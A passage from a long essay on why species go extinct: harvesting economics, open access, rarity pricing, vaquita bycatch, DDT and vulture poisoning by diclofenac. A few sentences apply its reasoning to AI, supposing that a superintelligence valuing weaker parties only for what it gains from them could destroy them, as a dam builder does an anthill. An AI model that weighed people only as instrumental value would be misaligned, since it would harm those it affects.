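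If hunting costs nothing, only the breeding counts. F′(x) is r(1 − 2x/K), so the best population is

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

The result doesn't change if every animal costs the same amount to catch and the price covers that cost. An owner with a discount rate of zero keeps half the carrying capacity. A more impatient owner keeps fewer, and one whose discount rate is at least r keeps none, because the animals can never multiply faster than r.

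### A herd of 100,000

The table covers a hypothetical slow-breeding species with a carrying capacity of 100,000 and an intrinsic growth rate of 5 per cent. The owner starts with all 100,000 animals, and hunting them costs nothing. It shows the owner's yearly income, in units of one animal's value, including both the harvest and the interest on the proceeds from selling the surplus at the start.

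| Animals kept | Yearly harvest | Total yearly income at δ = 2% | Total yearly income at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 | 6,250 |
| 30,000 | 1,050 | 2,450 | 8,050 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the most profitable population is 30,000. The yearly harvest is 200 animals below the largest that can be sustained, but the owner sells 20,000 more animals at the start, and the interest on that money is worth 400 animals a year.

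At a 10 per cent rate of return, selling the whole herd is far more profitable than harvesting it sustainably. The proceeds from 100,000 animals earn the equivalent of 10,000 animals a year, while the largest sustainable harvest is 1,250.

The example assumes that the owner can sell the whole herd at once without lowering the price. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979) drops the assumption that profit rises in proportion to the harvest. It finds that extinction could still be the best choice when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, but only if there are few animals to begin with.

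Even a patient owner may profit from killing off a small remaining population. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which they dwindle even if nobody hunts them. Cropper (1988) showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that for such a species, killing all the animals can be the most profitable choice at any discount rate if the starting population is small enough.

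The example also leaves out the value of the land. Suppose the herd's range could be used as pasture instead. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, keeping 30,000 animals would be worth 2,450 animals a year to the owner, while selling the whole herd would be worth 2,000 plus whatever the pasture earned. Selling the whole herd would therefore be more profitable if the pasture earned more than the value of 450 animals a year. Part of the motive for the killing would then be to clear the land, as it is when a farmer fells a forest.

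In the simpler version, the owner has nothing against the animals, but kills them to use them and values their survival only as future income. Unlike the pigeon hunters, who would have been better off if the species had lasted, this owner foresees the extinction and profits from it. The reasoning applies to any agent that values a weaker party only for what it can get from that party, though how impatient an AI would be is a separate question.

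People can also value a species just because it exists. Munro and Sumaila write that this existence value can restrain a public manager even if the last animals are as cheap to catch as the first. They expect private owners to give it little weight, because everyone shares the benefit and the owners can't charge for it. Governments may also be more patient than companies. After Norway's spring-spawning herring collapsed in the early 1970s, the government stopped the fishery for twenty years. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later judged this a sound investment that required a lot of patience.

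### What the last animal costs

When hunting has a cost, Clark's conditions for extinction are stricter. Munro and Sumaila give them as a price higher than the cost of catching the last animal, p > c(0), and a discount rate more than twice the growth rate, δ > 2r.

A rough argument shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the owner makes a profit of $100 on each animal at first and a few dollars on the last one. If costs rise more and more steeply as the animals get scarcer, most of the fall in profit comes near the end, and the average over the whole liquidation is more than $50. Selling a herd of N animals therefore brings in over $50N, which earns more than $50δN a year when invested. A steady harvest can take at most rN animals a year, for a profit of at most $100rN. Liquidation is therefore always more profitable if δ is more than 2r. When δ is between r and 2r, the outcome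 depends on how quickly costs rise.

For the herd in the example, the safe threshold for predicting extinction rises from 5 to 10 per cent. But the condition on price is often harder to meet. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, pointed out that when fish are scattered over the ocean, each fisherman catches fewer as their numbers fall, and the cost of catching another fish rises without limit. But when fish swim in schools, as the Peruvian anchovy does, a crew that finds a school may catch as many as ever, even if hardly any schools are left.

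Sinn was replying to the economist V. L. Smith, who had concluded that extinction could be the best policy for any species that grew slowly enough. Smith had assumed that each fisherman catches less when more fishermen join in, even if the number of fish stays the same. Under that assumption, a few fishermen could always make a profit, however rare the fish became. Sinn saw little reason to assume this. He assumed instead that a fisherman's catch depends only on the number of fish, and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive.

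The argument resumed in 2007, when Grafton and colleagues claimed in *Science* to have evidence that the most profitable stocks in real fisheries were larger than those giving the largest sustainable catch. They saw no threat of extinction even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila disputed this in 2010. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, discussing harvesting costs and the effect of a species' growth rate.

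Much of the disagreement concerned a formula for the catch, h = qEᵅxᵝ. Here E is the fishing effort, such as the number of boats at sea, x is the size of the stock, and q measures how easy the fish are to catch. The exponents α and β describe how strongly the catch responds to more effort and to more fish. If crews keep taking the same fraction of a shrinking stock, the cost per fish is proportional to x raised to the power (1 − α − β)/α.

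When α and β add up to more than 1, this cost rises without limit as the fish disappear, and deliberate extinction never pays. When they add up to 1 or less, the cost need not rise at all, and some combinations of price, cost and discount rate make extinction profitable. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton's side had estimated values for one of its own fisheries that added up to 1. Clark's result could therefore apply to that fishery. However, Munro and Sumaila were parties to the dispute, and estimates from a working fishery may be a poor guide to what the last few fish would cost to catch.

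### When nobody owns the animals

In most of the hunting described in the last section, anyone could take the animals and nobody owned them, so nobody gained by leaving some to breed. Economists call this open access, and H. S. Gordon worked out its consequences for fisheries in 1954.

Clark (2013) explains Gordon's theory in *Mathematics and Resource Management*. Suppose a day's hunting costs b, each animal sells for p, and a hunter catches a fraction q of the x living animals in a day. The day brings in pqx, so hunting is profitable as long as x is above b/(pq). People keep joining in until the population falls to that level.

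Suppose a day's hunting costs $50, an animal sells for $100, and a hunter catches one in every 20,000 living animals each day. With 100,000 animals, a hunter catches five a day and sells them for $500. With 10,000, the hunter averages half an animal a day, worth $50, which only covers the cost of hunting. The same species would yield far more if hunters left 50,000 alive. Clark adds that higher prices or cheaper hunting lower the population at which people stop.

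The economist Anthony Scott argued in 1955 that an owner who cared only about the current season would move toward the same level. Open access therefore has roughly the same effect as extreme impatience, even if every hunter wants the animals to last.

The theory also explains why hunting for profit might stop short of extinction. In the example, catching the last animal would take 20,000 days on average and cost $1,000,000, far more than the $100 its carcass is worth.

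This protection fails if the species is doomed before hunting stops paying. According to *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979), survival under open access depends on whether the minimum viable population is larger than the smallest population worth hunting. If the species in the example needed 12,000 animals to sustain itself, hunters who stopped at 10,000 would already have doomed it. Something like this may have happened to the passenger pigeon, if small flocks really could not survive.

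Hunters may also carry on longer than the simple theory implies. Someone who has already paid for a ship that is useless for anything else will keep sending it out as long as the catch covers fuel and wages. In the 1980s Robert McKelvey showed that this could push an open-access stock well below Gordon's level. In 1982 Clark and Lamberson applied a model with such ships to whaling and found that a slow-growing fishery could take several decades to adjust.

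Hunters severely reduced whale and tuna numbers without taking the last ones, which fits the theory. Clark had earlier concluded that it could pay to reduce blue whales to economic extinction, the point at which hunting is no longer worthwhile. Southern bluefin tuna survived heavy overfishing, but Bjørndal and Martin estimated in 2007 that it would take about twenty years to restore close to the best economic return. Governments also restricted catches, so neither case is a clean test of whether costs protect the last animals.

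### Prices that rise with rarity

Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues argue in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (2006) that the rising cost of hunting a scarce species normally saves the last animals, but that this protection can fail when buyers want an animal because it is rare, as the great auk's collectors did. Each death then makes the survivors more valuable. They call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the natural Allee effect, in which animals survive or breed less well as their numbers fall. The natural effect may have doomed the passenger pigeon's shrinking flocks.

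A high price alone does not make it profitable to hunt a species to extinction. In the example, the cost of catching an animal is $1,000,000 divided by the number left, so it doubles each time the population halves. If collectors paid $20,000 for a skin, hunting would be profitable only until 50 animals were left. For hunting to stay profitable down to the last animal, the price would have to at least match the cost at every population size, including $1,000,000 for the last one.

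If an animal's price rises fast enough as it becomes rarer, the species has a tipping point. Above it, the population settles at a level where hunters break even, as it does under ordinary open access. But if something pushes the population below the tipping point, the price rises faster than the cost of hunting, more people hunt, and the animals die out.

Courchamp and colleagues found several markets in which rarer animals cost more. Villagers in Papua New Guinea charged insect collectors more for rare butterflies, even allowing for wing size. The correlation was moderate (Kendall's τ = −0.39, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect one). Trophy hunters also paid more to shoot the rarer of 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives (τ = −0.34). However, the researchers judged the rarity of these animals by their legal protection. Governments issue few permits to shoot protected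 animals, which could raise the price even if hunters didn't care about rarity.

Courchamp and colleagues also looked at what happened when CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, moved a species into its most restrictive category. Of 133 species that had moved, 89 had some reported illegal trade, and in 23 of those the trade peaked within a year of the change. This evidence is less compelling than they say, because the other 66 species had no marked peak, and dealers may have rushed to get stock before the rules tightened.

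The white abalone, a Californian shellfish, is better evidence because the data cover one species over time. Between 1972 and 1992 the price rose steeply as the catch per ship fell. The species declined by more than 99.99 per cent, and the fishery closed in 1996. Any popular food may cost more when there is less of it, so this doesn't prove that diners wanted abalone *because* it was rare. But whatever the reason for the price rise, fishing can still drive the species to extinction if the price covers the cost of finding the last ones.

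Collectors can create the same danger for a newly described species. Soon after scientists described the turtle *Chelodina mccordi*, from the small Indonesian island of Roti, pet buyers abroad were paying $1,500 or more for one. By 2006 it was nearly extinct in the wild.

None of these cases shows that the price kept pace with the cost of harvesting down to the last animal. Courchamp and colleagues admit that correlation does not prove causation. They say the only true test would be to track demand for one species as it becomes rarer, which they think is not feasible. In a later paper, Angulo and Courchamp conceded that nobody had yet shown even that people value rarity, and set out to measure whether they do.

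### Hunters who live off commoner species

A rare species can also die out while selling at an ordinary price, if harvesting other species covers the cost of the hunt. *Opportunistic exploitation*, by Branch, Lobo and Purcell, describes how this happens in fishing, hunting and logging. People go after the most valuable species first and make it rare. They then turn to more common, cheaper species, but still take the valuable one whenever they come across it.

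Suppose the hunters in the example start to earn $40 a day from more common animals. The rare ones then need to cover only the other $10 of the day's costs, so the population at which hunting stops paying falls from 10,000 to 2,000. If the more common animals bring in $50 or more, that threshold falls to zero. The hunters are still killing rare animals for use, and it pays them to take one whenever they meet it, no matter how long it has been since anyone saw one.

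In the model from *Modeling opportunistic exploitation* (Thurner, Converse and Branch, 2021), the danger to the rare species depends mostly on how abundant the more common species is and how much money it brings in, and less on how easily hunters can catch it and how fast it grows. A valuable rare species is most at risk alongside a cheap and plentiful one.

The Chinese bahaba, a fish whose swim bladder is used in traditional medicine, may be an example, although Courchamp and colleagues present it as a case of rarity value. In the 1990s fishermen caught fewer than six a year, less than 1 per cent of the 1960s catch, yet between 100 and 200 boats still tried for it. One large swim bladder sold for $64,000 in the 1980s. Even if each of six fish had fetched that much, 100 boats would have earned an average of less than $4,000 each that year. Most crews probably lived on other fish and kept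 going partly in the hope of catching a bahaba, so the income from other fish and the bahaba's rarity value may both have sustained the hunt.

Researchers had modelled the two drivers separately until *Multiple co-occurring bioeconomic drivers of overexploitation can accelerate rare species extinction risk* (2023) combined them for the wildlife trade. As the title indicates, the combination can hasten extinction. Hunters who can switch to a more common species can stay in business long enough to kill the last of the animals they preferred, although the ability to switch had seemed a reason to doubt that they could wipe out a species.

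## Animals killed by accident in fishing gear

Fishing crews also kill animals they have no use for, which get caught in gear set for other species. This is called bycatch. Porpoises drown in nets because they can't get to the surface to breathe, and albatrosses drown when they take baited hooks and sink with the line. *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales* (Sonne, Lam and colleagues, 2024) estimates that gillnets, which hang in the water like long mesh walls, killed about 50,000 dolphins, porpoises and other toothed whales a year between 1990 and 2020.

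The rising cost of finding the last animals often protects a hunted species, but it doesn't protect a bycatch species, because nobody is looking for it. A crew decides how many nets to set from the price of the fish it wants and the cost of a day at sea. Neither changes when porpoises become scarce, so each surviving porpoise still faces as many nets as before.

### The share killed and the growth rate

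Suppose crews set E nets a year, and each net has a small chance q of killing any particular animal. The share of the population killed each year is then roughly m = qE. If the population otherwise grows logistically, as in Clark's model, it changes each year by

rx(1 − x/K) − mx.

When m is smaller than r, the population settles at K(1 − m/r). For example, with a growth rate of 4 per cent and 1 per cent killed, the population stays at three-quarters of its original size indefinitely. When m stays above r, births can't keep up with deaths at any population size, and the animals die out.

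If the nets kill 10 per cent of the animals a year, a small population shrinks by about 6 per cent a year and halves roughly every 12 years. Starting from 600 animals, fewer than ten would remain after about 70 years. The decline is slower at the end than in the great auk simulations, where hunters took the same *number* of birds every year. But it doesn't stop, and once only a handful are left, chance events can kill them all.

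The number of animals killed is a poor guide to the danger to a species. Sonne and colleagues report that gillnets kill about 20,000 of the roughly two million striped dolphins each year, and the species is not threatened. Gillnets kill only about five Māui dolphins a year, but this New Zealand subspecies has a population of 57, so the yearly loss is 8.8 per cent. These figures are rough because they combine data from observer programmes, strandings and fishermen's reports.

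The model also assumes that fishing continues at the same rate and that the nets cover the species' whole range. A species may survive if the target fish run out first, or if some of its members live where nobody fishes.

### The vaquita

The vaquita, a porpoise about 1.5 metres long, has no such refuge. It lives only in the northern Gulf of California, Mexico, where crews set gillnets for shrimp and fish. Scientific American puts its 1997 population at 567. The 2008 estimate comes from *Exploring Trade-Offs between Fisheries and Conservation of the Vaquita Porpoise*, and the later estimates in the table come from *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* (Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2019).

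| Year | Estimated population | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 567 | |
| 2008 | 245 | 68–884 |
| 2015 | 100 | 47–191 |
| 2018 | 9 | 6–19 |

Between 1997 and 2008 the vaquita population fell by about 7 per cent a year, though this figure is very approximate because the 2008 estimate has a wide range. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues put the species' maximum growth rate at 4 per cent a year, or perhaps 6 per cent if females can calve every year. The early decline was therefore close to the worked example.

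The vaquita's decline then became much faster. Since about 2010, crews have illegally set gillnets throughout its range to catch totoaba, a large, endangered fish. The totoaba's swim bladder, which people use in Chinese medicine, can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia (Martinez and Morland, 2026, *Mexico shrinks protected area as world's rarest porpoise battles extinction*). In June 2026, officials in Hong Kong seized 246 bladders worth more than $3 million (Méndez, 2026, *Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar*). From 2015 to 2018, the vaquita population fell by about 46 per cent a year, though it can grow by at most 4 per cent a year. Crews still had reason to set nets as vaquitas became rarer, because totoaba remained valuable.

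Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues measured this decline with underwater sound detectors at 46 sites. Vaquitas click almost constantly to find their way, and each detector recorded an average of 4.37 clicks a day in 2011 and 0.052 in 2018. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations that applied the yearly changes in clicks to a 2015 population survey, then discarded those that left fewer animals than people had actually seen in 2017 and 2018. This left 2,388 simulations and raised the 2015 population estimate, which was originally about 60.

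People found ten vaquitas dead in gillnets between March 2016 and March 2019, a period in which several dozen must have disappeared. Nobody saw the others die, but disease is an unlikely explanation. Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and Taylor (2025) report in *Joint visual and acoustic survey finds vaquitas surviving and reproducing* that none of the animals looked unhealthy in 93 sightings since 2017.

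The collapse has since slowed or stopped. Observers on recent surveys pooled their judgments of how many different vaquitas they saw. *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025) reports a 67 per cent probability that they saw 8 to 12 in 2023, a 75 per cent probability of 6 to 8 in 2024, and a 67 per cent probability of 7 to 10 in 2025. These are minimum numbers, because some vaquitas were probably elsewhere or out of sight. In much of the 2025 survey, wind and swell left only about a 20 per cent chance of spotting a vaquita directly in the ship's path. The higher count in 2025 than in 2024 therefore doesn't show a recovery, but a continuing loss of 46 per cent a year would have been obvious.

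A ten-day expedition in May 2026 had even worse weather and produced three brief sightings but no new count. The team had promised a new estimate of the whole population for early 2026. In August, Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* that the estimate was still to come.

A population of ten vaquitas growing at 4 per cent a year would add about one animal every two and a half years, so one drowning in that time would cancel the gain.

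### Why the gillnet bans failed

Mexico created a refuge for the vaquita in 2005. In May 2015 it banned gillnets throughout the species' range for two years and paid fishermen $74 million in compensation. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues found no evidence that the vaquita's decline slowed afterwards.

CIRVA (2026), the report of the international scientific committee that advises Mexico on the vaquita, explains some of the failure. Barbara Taylor, a biologist at the meeting, said that officials at San Felipe had inspected small boats loaded with gillnets and let them go to sea. Boats in the region declared no shrimp in 2018 but 1,080 tonnes in 2023. Observers rarely saw crews using the small trawl nets that most permits allow, and CIRVA concludes that gillnets probably still caught most of the shrimp.

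The crews had no good substitute. CIRVA first called for research on safer gear in 1999, but reported little progress between 2018 and 2024. Trials often took place where fish were scarce, so the new gear caught little and won few supporters. Other boats also obstructed the trials. In 2015 the committee complained that the government was paying people not to fish instead of rewarding them for changing their gear.

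In 2022 the Mexican navy began sinking concrete blocks with three-metre hooks that snag nets, a measure that worked without the crews' agreement. The blocks and patrols have nearly eliminated gillnets from a small sanctuary. Regeneración's *Aumenta población de Vaquita marina* (2026) reports the government's claim that the number of boats entering the sanctuary's core, the Zero Tolerance Area, fell from 171 to four in two years. CIRVA calls the blocks the only approach that has effectively protected vaquitas. However, surveys in 2019 and 2021 had already suggested that the steep decline was over, so the blocks can't be the whole explanation. The sanctuary also covers only 12 per cent of the area that vaquitas used in 2015, and all three sightings in May 2026 were outside the Zero Tolerance Area.

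In October 2026 Mexico cut the area of the gillnet ban by 86 per cent, from 11,106 to 1,562 square kilometres. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs CIRVA and works for the government's conservation agency, defends the change in Aristegui Noticias' *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina* (2026). He argues that patrols should concentrate where vaquitas live, because nobody could police the larger area and much of it had no recent sightings. The biologist Gerardo Ceballos told Martinez and Morland that Mexico lacked the capacity to enforce even the smaller ban. The Center for Biological Diversity says in *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) that the new rules also open a shipping corridor through the Zero Tolerance Area and delay satellite tracking for a year.

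Rojas-Bracho is right that an unenforced ban protects nothing. But the proposal that CIRVA broadly supported in 2025 depended on better enforcement, and it covered about 4,884 square kilometres, three times the area Mexico chose. According to Méndez (2026), in *México llega a CITES presumiendo supuestos avances en protección de vaquita marina*, crews respect the ban in only 225 square kilometres. A Mexican court has since partly suspended the new rules after a preliminary finding that they weaken protection, according to Excélsior's *Reconoce Tribunal retroceso ambiental en nueva regulación pesquera*.

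### The baiji and the barndoor skate

Samuel Turvey and his colleagues concluded in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* (2007) that the baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze and a neighbouring river in China, was probably extinct and that bycatch was the likely cause. As few as 13 may have been left by the late 1990s. In November and December 2006, the team spent six weeks searching the baiji's whole historical range in the main channel of the Yangtze, watching from more than one boat and listening with underwater microphones, and found none. Scientific American's *Endangered-porpoise numbers fall to just 250* dates the last sighting to 2007.

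The evidence that bycatch is to blame is less direct for the baiji than for the vaquita. The Yangtze also had heavy shipping, pollution and dams, and nobody was tracking the baiji's numbers every summer. But the crews on the river were catching ordinary food fish, so if Turvey's team is right, bycatch can drive a species extinct even without a luxury trade like the one in totoaba.

The barndoor skate, a large relative of the rays, fared better than the vaquita. Trawlers in the north-west Atlantic caught it while fishing for other species. In 1998 Jill Casey and Ransom Myers reported in *Science* that research trawls off southern Newfoundland had caught the skate in 10 per cent of hauls in the early 1950s but not once in the 20 years before their paper. They warned that it could become the first well-documented extinction of a marine fish. Other researchers later found skates in deeper water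 that the surveys had missed. The United States had closed large parts of Georges Bank to trawling in 1994, and by 2016 its fisheries agency considered the stock in its waters rebuilt. Unlike the vaquita, the skate had a wide range that included places the nets didn't reach.

### Gear and closures that reduced the deaths

Changes in gear have sometimes cut bycatch sharply. Scott Kraus and colleagues reported in 1997 on a trial off New England of pingers, small devices that make a warning noise. Gillnets with working pingers caught two harbour porpoises, while about the same number with silent pingers caught 25, a difference of 92 per cent. Even a cut this large might not have saved the vaquita at the height of the totoaba fishing. If nets were killing 48 per cent of the population each year, a 92 per cent cut would still have left them killing nearly 4 per cent, about as many as the species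 could replace.

Namibia's government required longline boats to tow bird-scaring lines, whose streamers keep seabirds away from the hooks. Da Rocha and colleagues (2021) estimated that the fleet killed about 22,000 seabirds in 2009 and about 200 in 2018. The crews had little reason to object, since the lines are cheap and a crew loses a chance to catch a fish when a bird takes the bait.

Closing a fishery costs much more. In 2021 China began a ten-year ban on fishing in the Yangtze. The ban came too late for the baiji, but the Yangtze finless porpoise still survived. Survey estimates of the porpoise's population rose from 1,012 in 2017 to 1,249 in 2022. The increase is encouraging, but the ban was in force for less than two years of that period, so earlier protection may have contributed.

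Remedies that protect some species can also harm others. Sonne and colleagues note that tuna fleets in the Indian Ocean could spare some species by replacing gillnets with longlines, but might then catch more of others.

### Foreseen deaths that nobody wants

The totoaba crews would lose nothing if every vaquita swam around their nets, so the deaths are a side effect by the test used for the dam and the mine. There is no sign that anyone sets nets to kill vaquitas, even if some people resent the restrictions. A fisherman who blames the vaquita for the bans might be glad to see it gone, and in 2019 people removed so many acoustic detectors that scientists couldn't estimate that year's trend.

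Scientists have been warning about the nets for more than 25 years, and the crews and officials know that gillnets kill vaquitas. They aren't wholly indifferent to the species. CIRVA writes that all parties agree vaquitas should be saved, and Mexico spent $74 million on compensation when perhaps a hundred were alive. People can evidently care somewhat about a species and still bring it to the edge of extinction if each of them cares more about something else.

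Ceballos says a "very minimal investment" by the government would protect the vaquita. Even $74 million is small compared with the permanent loss of a species. But much of the cost of preventing that loss falls on the people who decide whether to set a net, and they aren't charged for the loss itself. As with the pigeon hunters, an animal that one crew spares may die in another crew's net. The bird-scaring lines in Namibia were a much smaller burden on the people who had to use them.

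In Hawking's example, one engineer is in charge of the dam and could decide to spare the anthill. A single superintelligence with control over its own projects would be in the same position. The vaquita's decline is therefore better evidence about many competing agents than about a single agent that cares slightly about its victims.

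## Wildlife poisoned by chemicals meant for other purposes

Unlike Mexican fishing crews, who know that their nets drown vaquitas, most farmers who poisoned falcons and vultures did not know they were doing it. The birds died somewhere else or laid eggs that broke, and scientists took years to work out why.

A farmer who sprays a field with insecticide wants to kill the beetles on the crop, which is killing to remove a pest. If a falcon dies from the same spray, its death is a side effect. Farmers gave the painkiller diclofenac to sick cattle without meaning to kill any animal, and it killed millions of vultures.

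### DDT and birds of prey

After the Second World War, farmers began using the insecticide DDT on crop pests, and health authorities used it on the mosquitoes that spread malaria. DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so animals store it in their bodies, mostly as a related compound called DDE.

The stored chemical becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, a process ecologists call biomagnification. Suppose a predator eats a tenth of its own weight in prey every day, absorbs all the DDE in it, and gets rid of 1 per cent of its store a day. The store grows until the daily loss equals the daily intake, at which point DDE is ten times as concentrated in the predator as in its prey. If small birds concentrate DDE tenfold from insects and a falcon does the same from small birds, the concentration in the falcon is a hundred times that in the insects. If an animal could clear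 half its store each day, its concentration would stay below that in its food.

DDE reduces the calcium a bird puts into her eggshells, and thin shells break during incubation. A poisoned falcon could therefore look healthy and still raise no young.

The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe wanted to know why peregrine falcons were breaking their own eggs, so he compared shells from different years in museum and private collections. He couldn't measure the thickness of intact shells directly, so as a proxy he divided each shell's weight by its length times its breadth. In 1967 he reported that peregrine shells had abruptly become about a fifth lighter for their size from around 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found similar changes in American collections. The timing alone doesn't prove that DDT was responsible, because much else changed after the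 war. But other researchers then fed DDE, which DDT breaks down into, to captive kestrels and ducks, and the birds laid eggs with thinner shells.

Other insecticides killed adult birds outright. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) attributes the peregrine's decline largely to the cyclodienes, a group that includes aldrin and dieldrin. Farmers coated seeds with them, seed-eating birds died in large numbers, and falcons that hunted those birds built up lethal doses. How much of the decline each group of chemicals caused is hard to determine, but the cyclodienes can't explain the thin eggshells, which appeared several years before cyclodiene seed coatings became common. By the mid-1960s peregrines had stopped breeding in the eastern United States.

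Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the problem to public attention in 1962. Ten years later the US Environmental Protection Agency ended most farm uses of DDT but still allowed it for public health. Most countries have since banned or restricted DDT and the cyclodienes under the Stockholm Convention, which came into force in 2004. Peregrines recovered in Britain after the bans, according to *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) and heavy metals in the egg*. *Falcon genomics in the context of conservation, speciation, and human culture* reports that the species is listed as Least Concern on the Red List.

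DDT itself has been slower to disappear. *Temporal trends (1972–2017) and spatial differences of persistent halogenated aromatic hydrocarbons* found that concentrations of DDT and its relatives in Finnish osprey eggs fell by about 8 per cent a year between 1992 and 2006, halving roughly every eight years. *Continuing Persistence and Biomagnification of DDT and Metabolites* describes young robins from old fruit orchards in western Canada that were exposed to DDE in the egg, decades after the main period of spraying. Their brains were 15 per cent smaller than those of other robins.

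### Diclofenac and vultures

India has more than 500 million farm animals. Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that died without halal slaughter, so farmers used to leave dead cattle in the open for vultures. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) reports that vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* says the three main vulture species together numbered tens of millions.

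Doctors had prescribed diclofenac to people since the 1970s. When its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began selling cheap versions, and by 1994 farmers were giving it to cattle. In 1996, observers at Keoladeo National Park found only half of the 353 pairs of vultures that had nested there in 1984. Some people suspected a new disease or pesticides, and some thought Western countries were poisoning the birds.

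Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues identified the cause in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004). Of the 259 dead white-backed vultures they examined, 219 had visceral gout, a crust of uric acid on the internal organs usually caused by kidney failure. Tests on the fresher bodies ruled out the heavy metals, viruses and pesticides known to damage birds' kidneys. Since the vultures lived mainly on dead livestock, the team asked vets and drug sellers which livestock medicines were both harmful to kidneys and absorbed when swallowed. Only diclofenac met both criteria. They found it in all 25 of the tested vultures that had died of kidney failure and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes.

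They then fed captive vultures meat from buffalo and goats that had received the drug.

| Dose from the meat (mg per kg of vulture) | Vultures | Deaths from kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 0.005–0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 10 |

This is unusually strong evidence for a cause of wildlife decline, because the same damage appeared in wild birds and in the experiment. But the researchers used livestock slaughtered soon after treatment, so the experiment could not show how often wild vultures ate a lethal meal.

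They wouldn't need to do so very often. Suppose a vulture feeds from a different carcass every three days, or about 122 times a year. If one carcass in 200 is lethal, the bird's chance of surviving a year of meals is 0.995¹²², or about 54 per cent. Poisoning would therefore kill about 46 per cent of the vultures each year, too many to replace when a pair raises at most one chick a year. *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* (2004) used a simulation of the population and found that between one lethal carcass in 760 and one in 130 was enough to produce the declines of 22 to 50 per cent a year seen in surveys. The danger to each vulture also stays the same as vultures become scarce, as it does for porpoises among nets.

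In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) tested the livers of 1,848 dead farm animals and found diclofenac in 10 per cent, though often too little to kill a vulture. From the amounts they found, they predicted that the vultures would decline by 80 to 99 per cent a year. Road counts had shown a decline of 48 per cent, so the prediction may be too high, but it is imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. The dead animals evidently contained more than enough diclofenac to explain the crash in vulture numbers.

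By 2007, white-backed vultures had fallen to 0.1 per cent of their early-1990s numbers, and the other two species combined had fallen to 3.2 per cent, according to *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed*.

### The bans and the vultures today

India, Nepal and Pakistan banned diclofenac for livestock in 2006, and Bangladesh followed in 2010. The vultures' decline slowed, but some farmers kept treating livestock with diclofenac made for people. Others switched to related painkillers, several of which also kill vultures. India has since banned three of these for livestock: ketoprofen, aceclofenac and nimesulide.

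*The continued threat of toxic NSAIDs to critically endangered Gyps vultures* (Mallord, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) reports on undercover visits to pharmacies between 2012 and 2024. Diclofenac still made up as much as 25 per cent of sales in Rajasthan, but had declined in the parts of India where conservationists had campaigned against it. The pharmacies sold 14 NSAIDs. Researchers have tested only six of them on vultures, according to Hindustan Times' *Lest we forget Jatayu, the cleanliness soldier*. Flunixin, which particularly worries Mallord and colleagues, was spreading quickly in Bangladesh, and no country in the region had banned it.

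Meloxicam, a safe alternative, made up 85 to 100 per cent of the drugs on offer in Nepal, but only 25 to 45 per cent elsewhere. White-backed vultures in Nepal increased by 22 per cent a year between 2013 and 2018. That is faster than they can breed, so some had probably moved in from India.

Reports from 2026 differ on whether India's vultures are recovering. *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes* (Choudhary, 2026) describes a slow recovery, while Hindustan Times quotes Mallord and colleagues as finding "no evidence that they are beginning to recover". Observers driving fixed routes in India counted 102 white-backed vultures in 2015 and 106 in 2022. Counts of the Indian vulture, one of the other two species, rose from 139 to 299 in the same surveys but were still below their 2002 level.

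The more hopeful reports rely partly on captive breeding and on counts in reserves. Business Standard's *India's vultures stage comeback as captive-breeding efforts gather pace* reports that breeding centres hold 740 vultures and have released 110, some of which now breed in the wild. Many of the releases are in tiger reserves, where the birds can eat wild deer instead of treated cattle. But vultures fly a long way, and one released bird travelled 750 kilometres in 17 days, so enforcement outside the reserves matters too. In January 2026, officials in Haryana took 93 drug samples from 113 pharmacies, according to Deccan Herald's *Haryana Vulture Safety*.

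### The human deaths that followed

Without vultures, carcasses rotted in fields and rivers. Feral dogs and rats ate some of the meat, but dogs leave much of it behind and spread rabies.

Frank and Sudarshan tried to measure the harm to people. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the crash, so they used maps of the birds' range to compare districts that had suited vultures well with those that had suited them poorly. Human death rates in the two groups moved together between 1988 and 1993, then diverged after farmers began giving diclofenac to cattle. The rate in the districts that had suited vultures well rose by an average of 4.7 per cent relative to the others. They estimated that this amounted to about 104,000 extra deaths a year among the 430 million people in the sampled districts.

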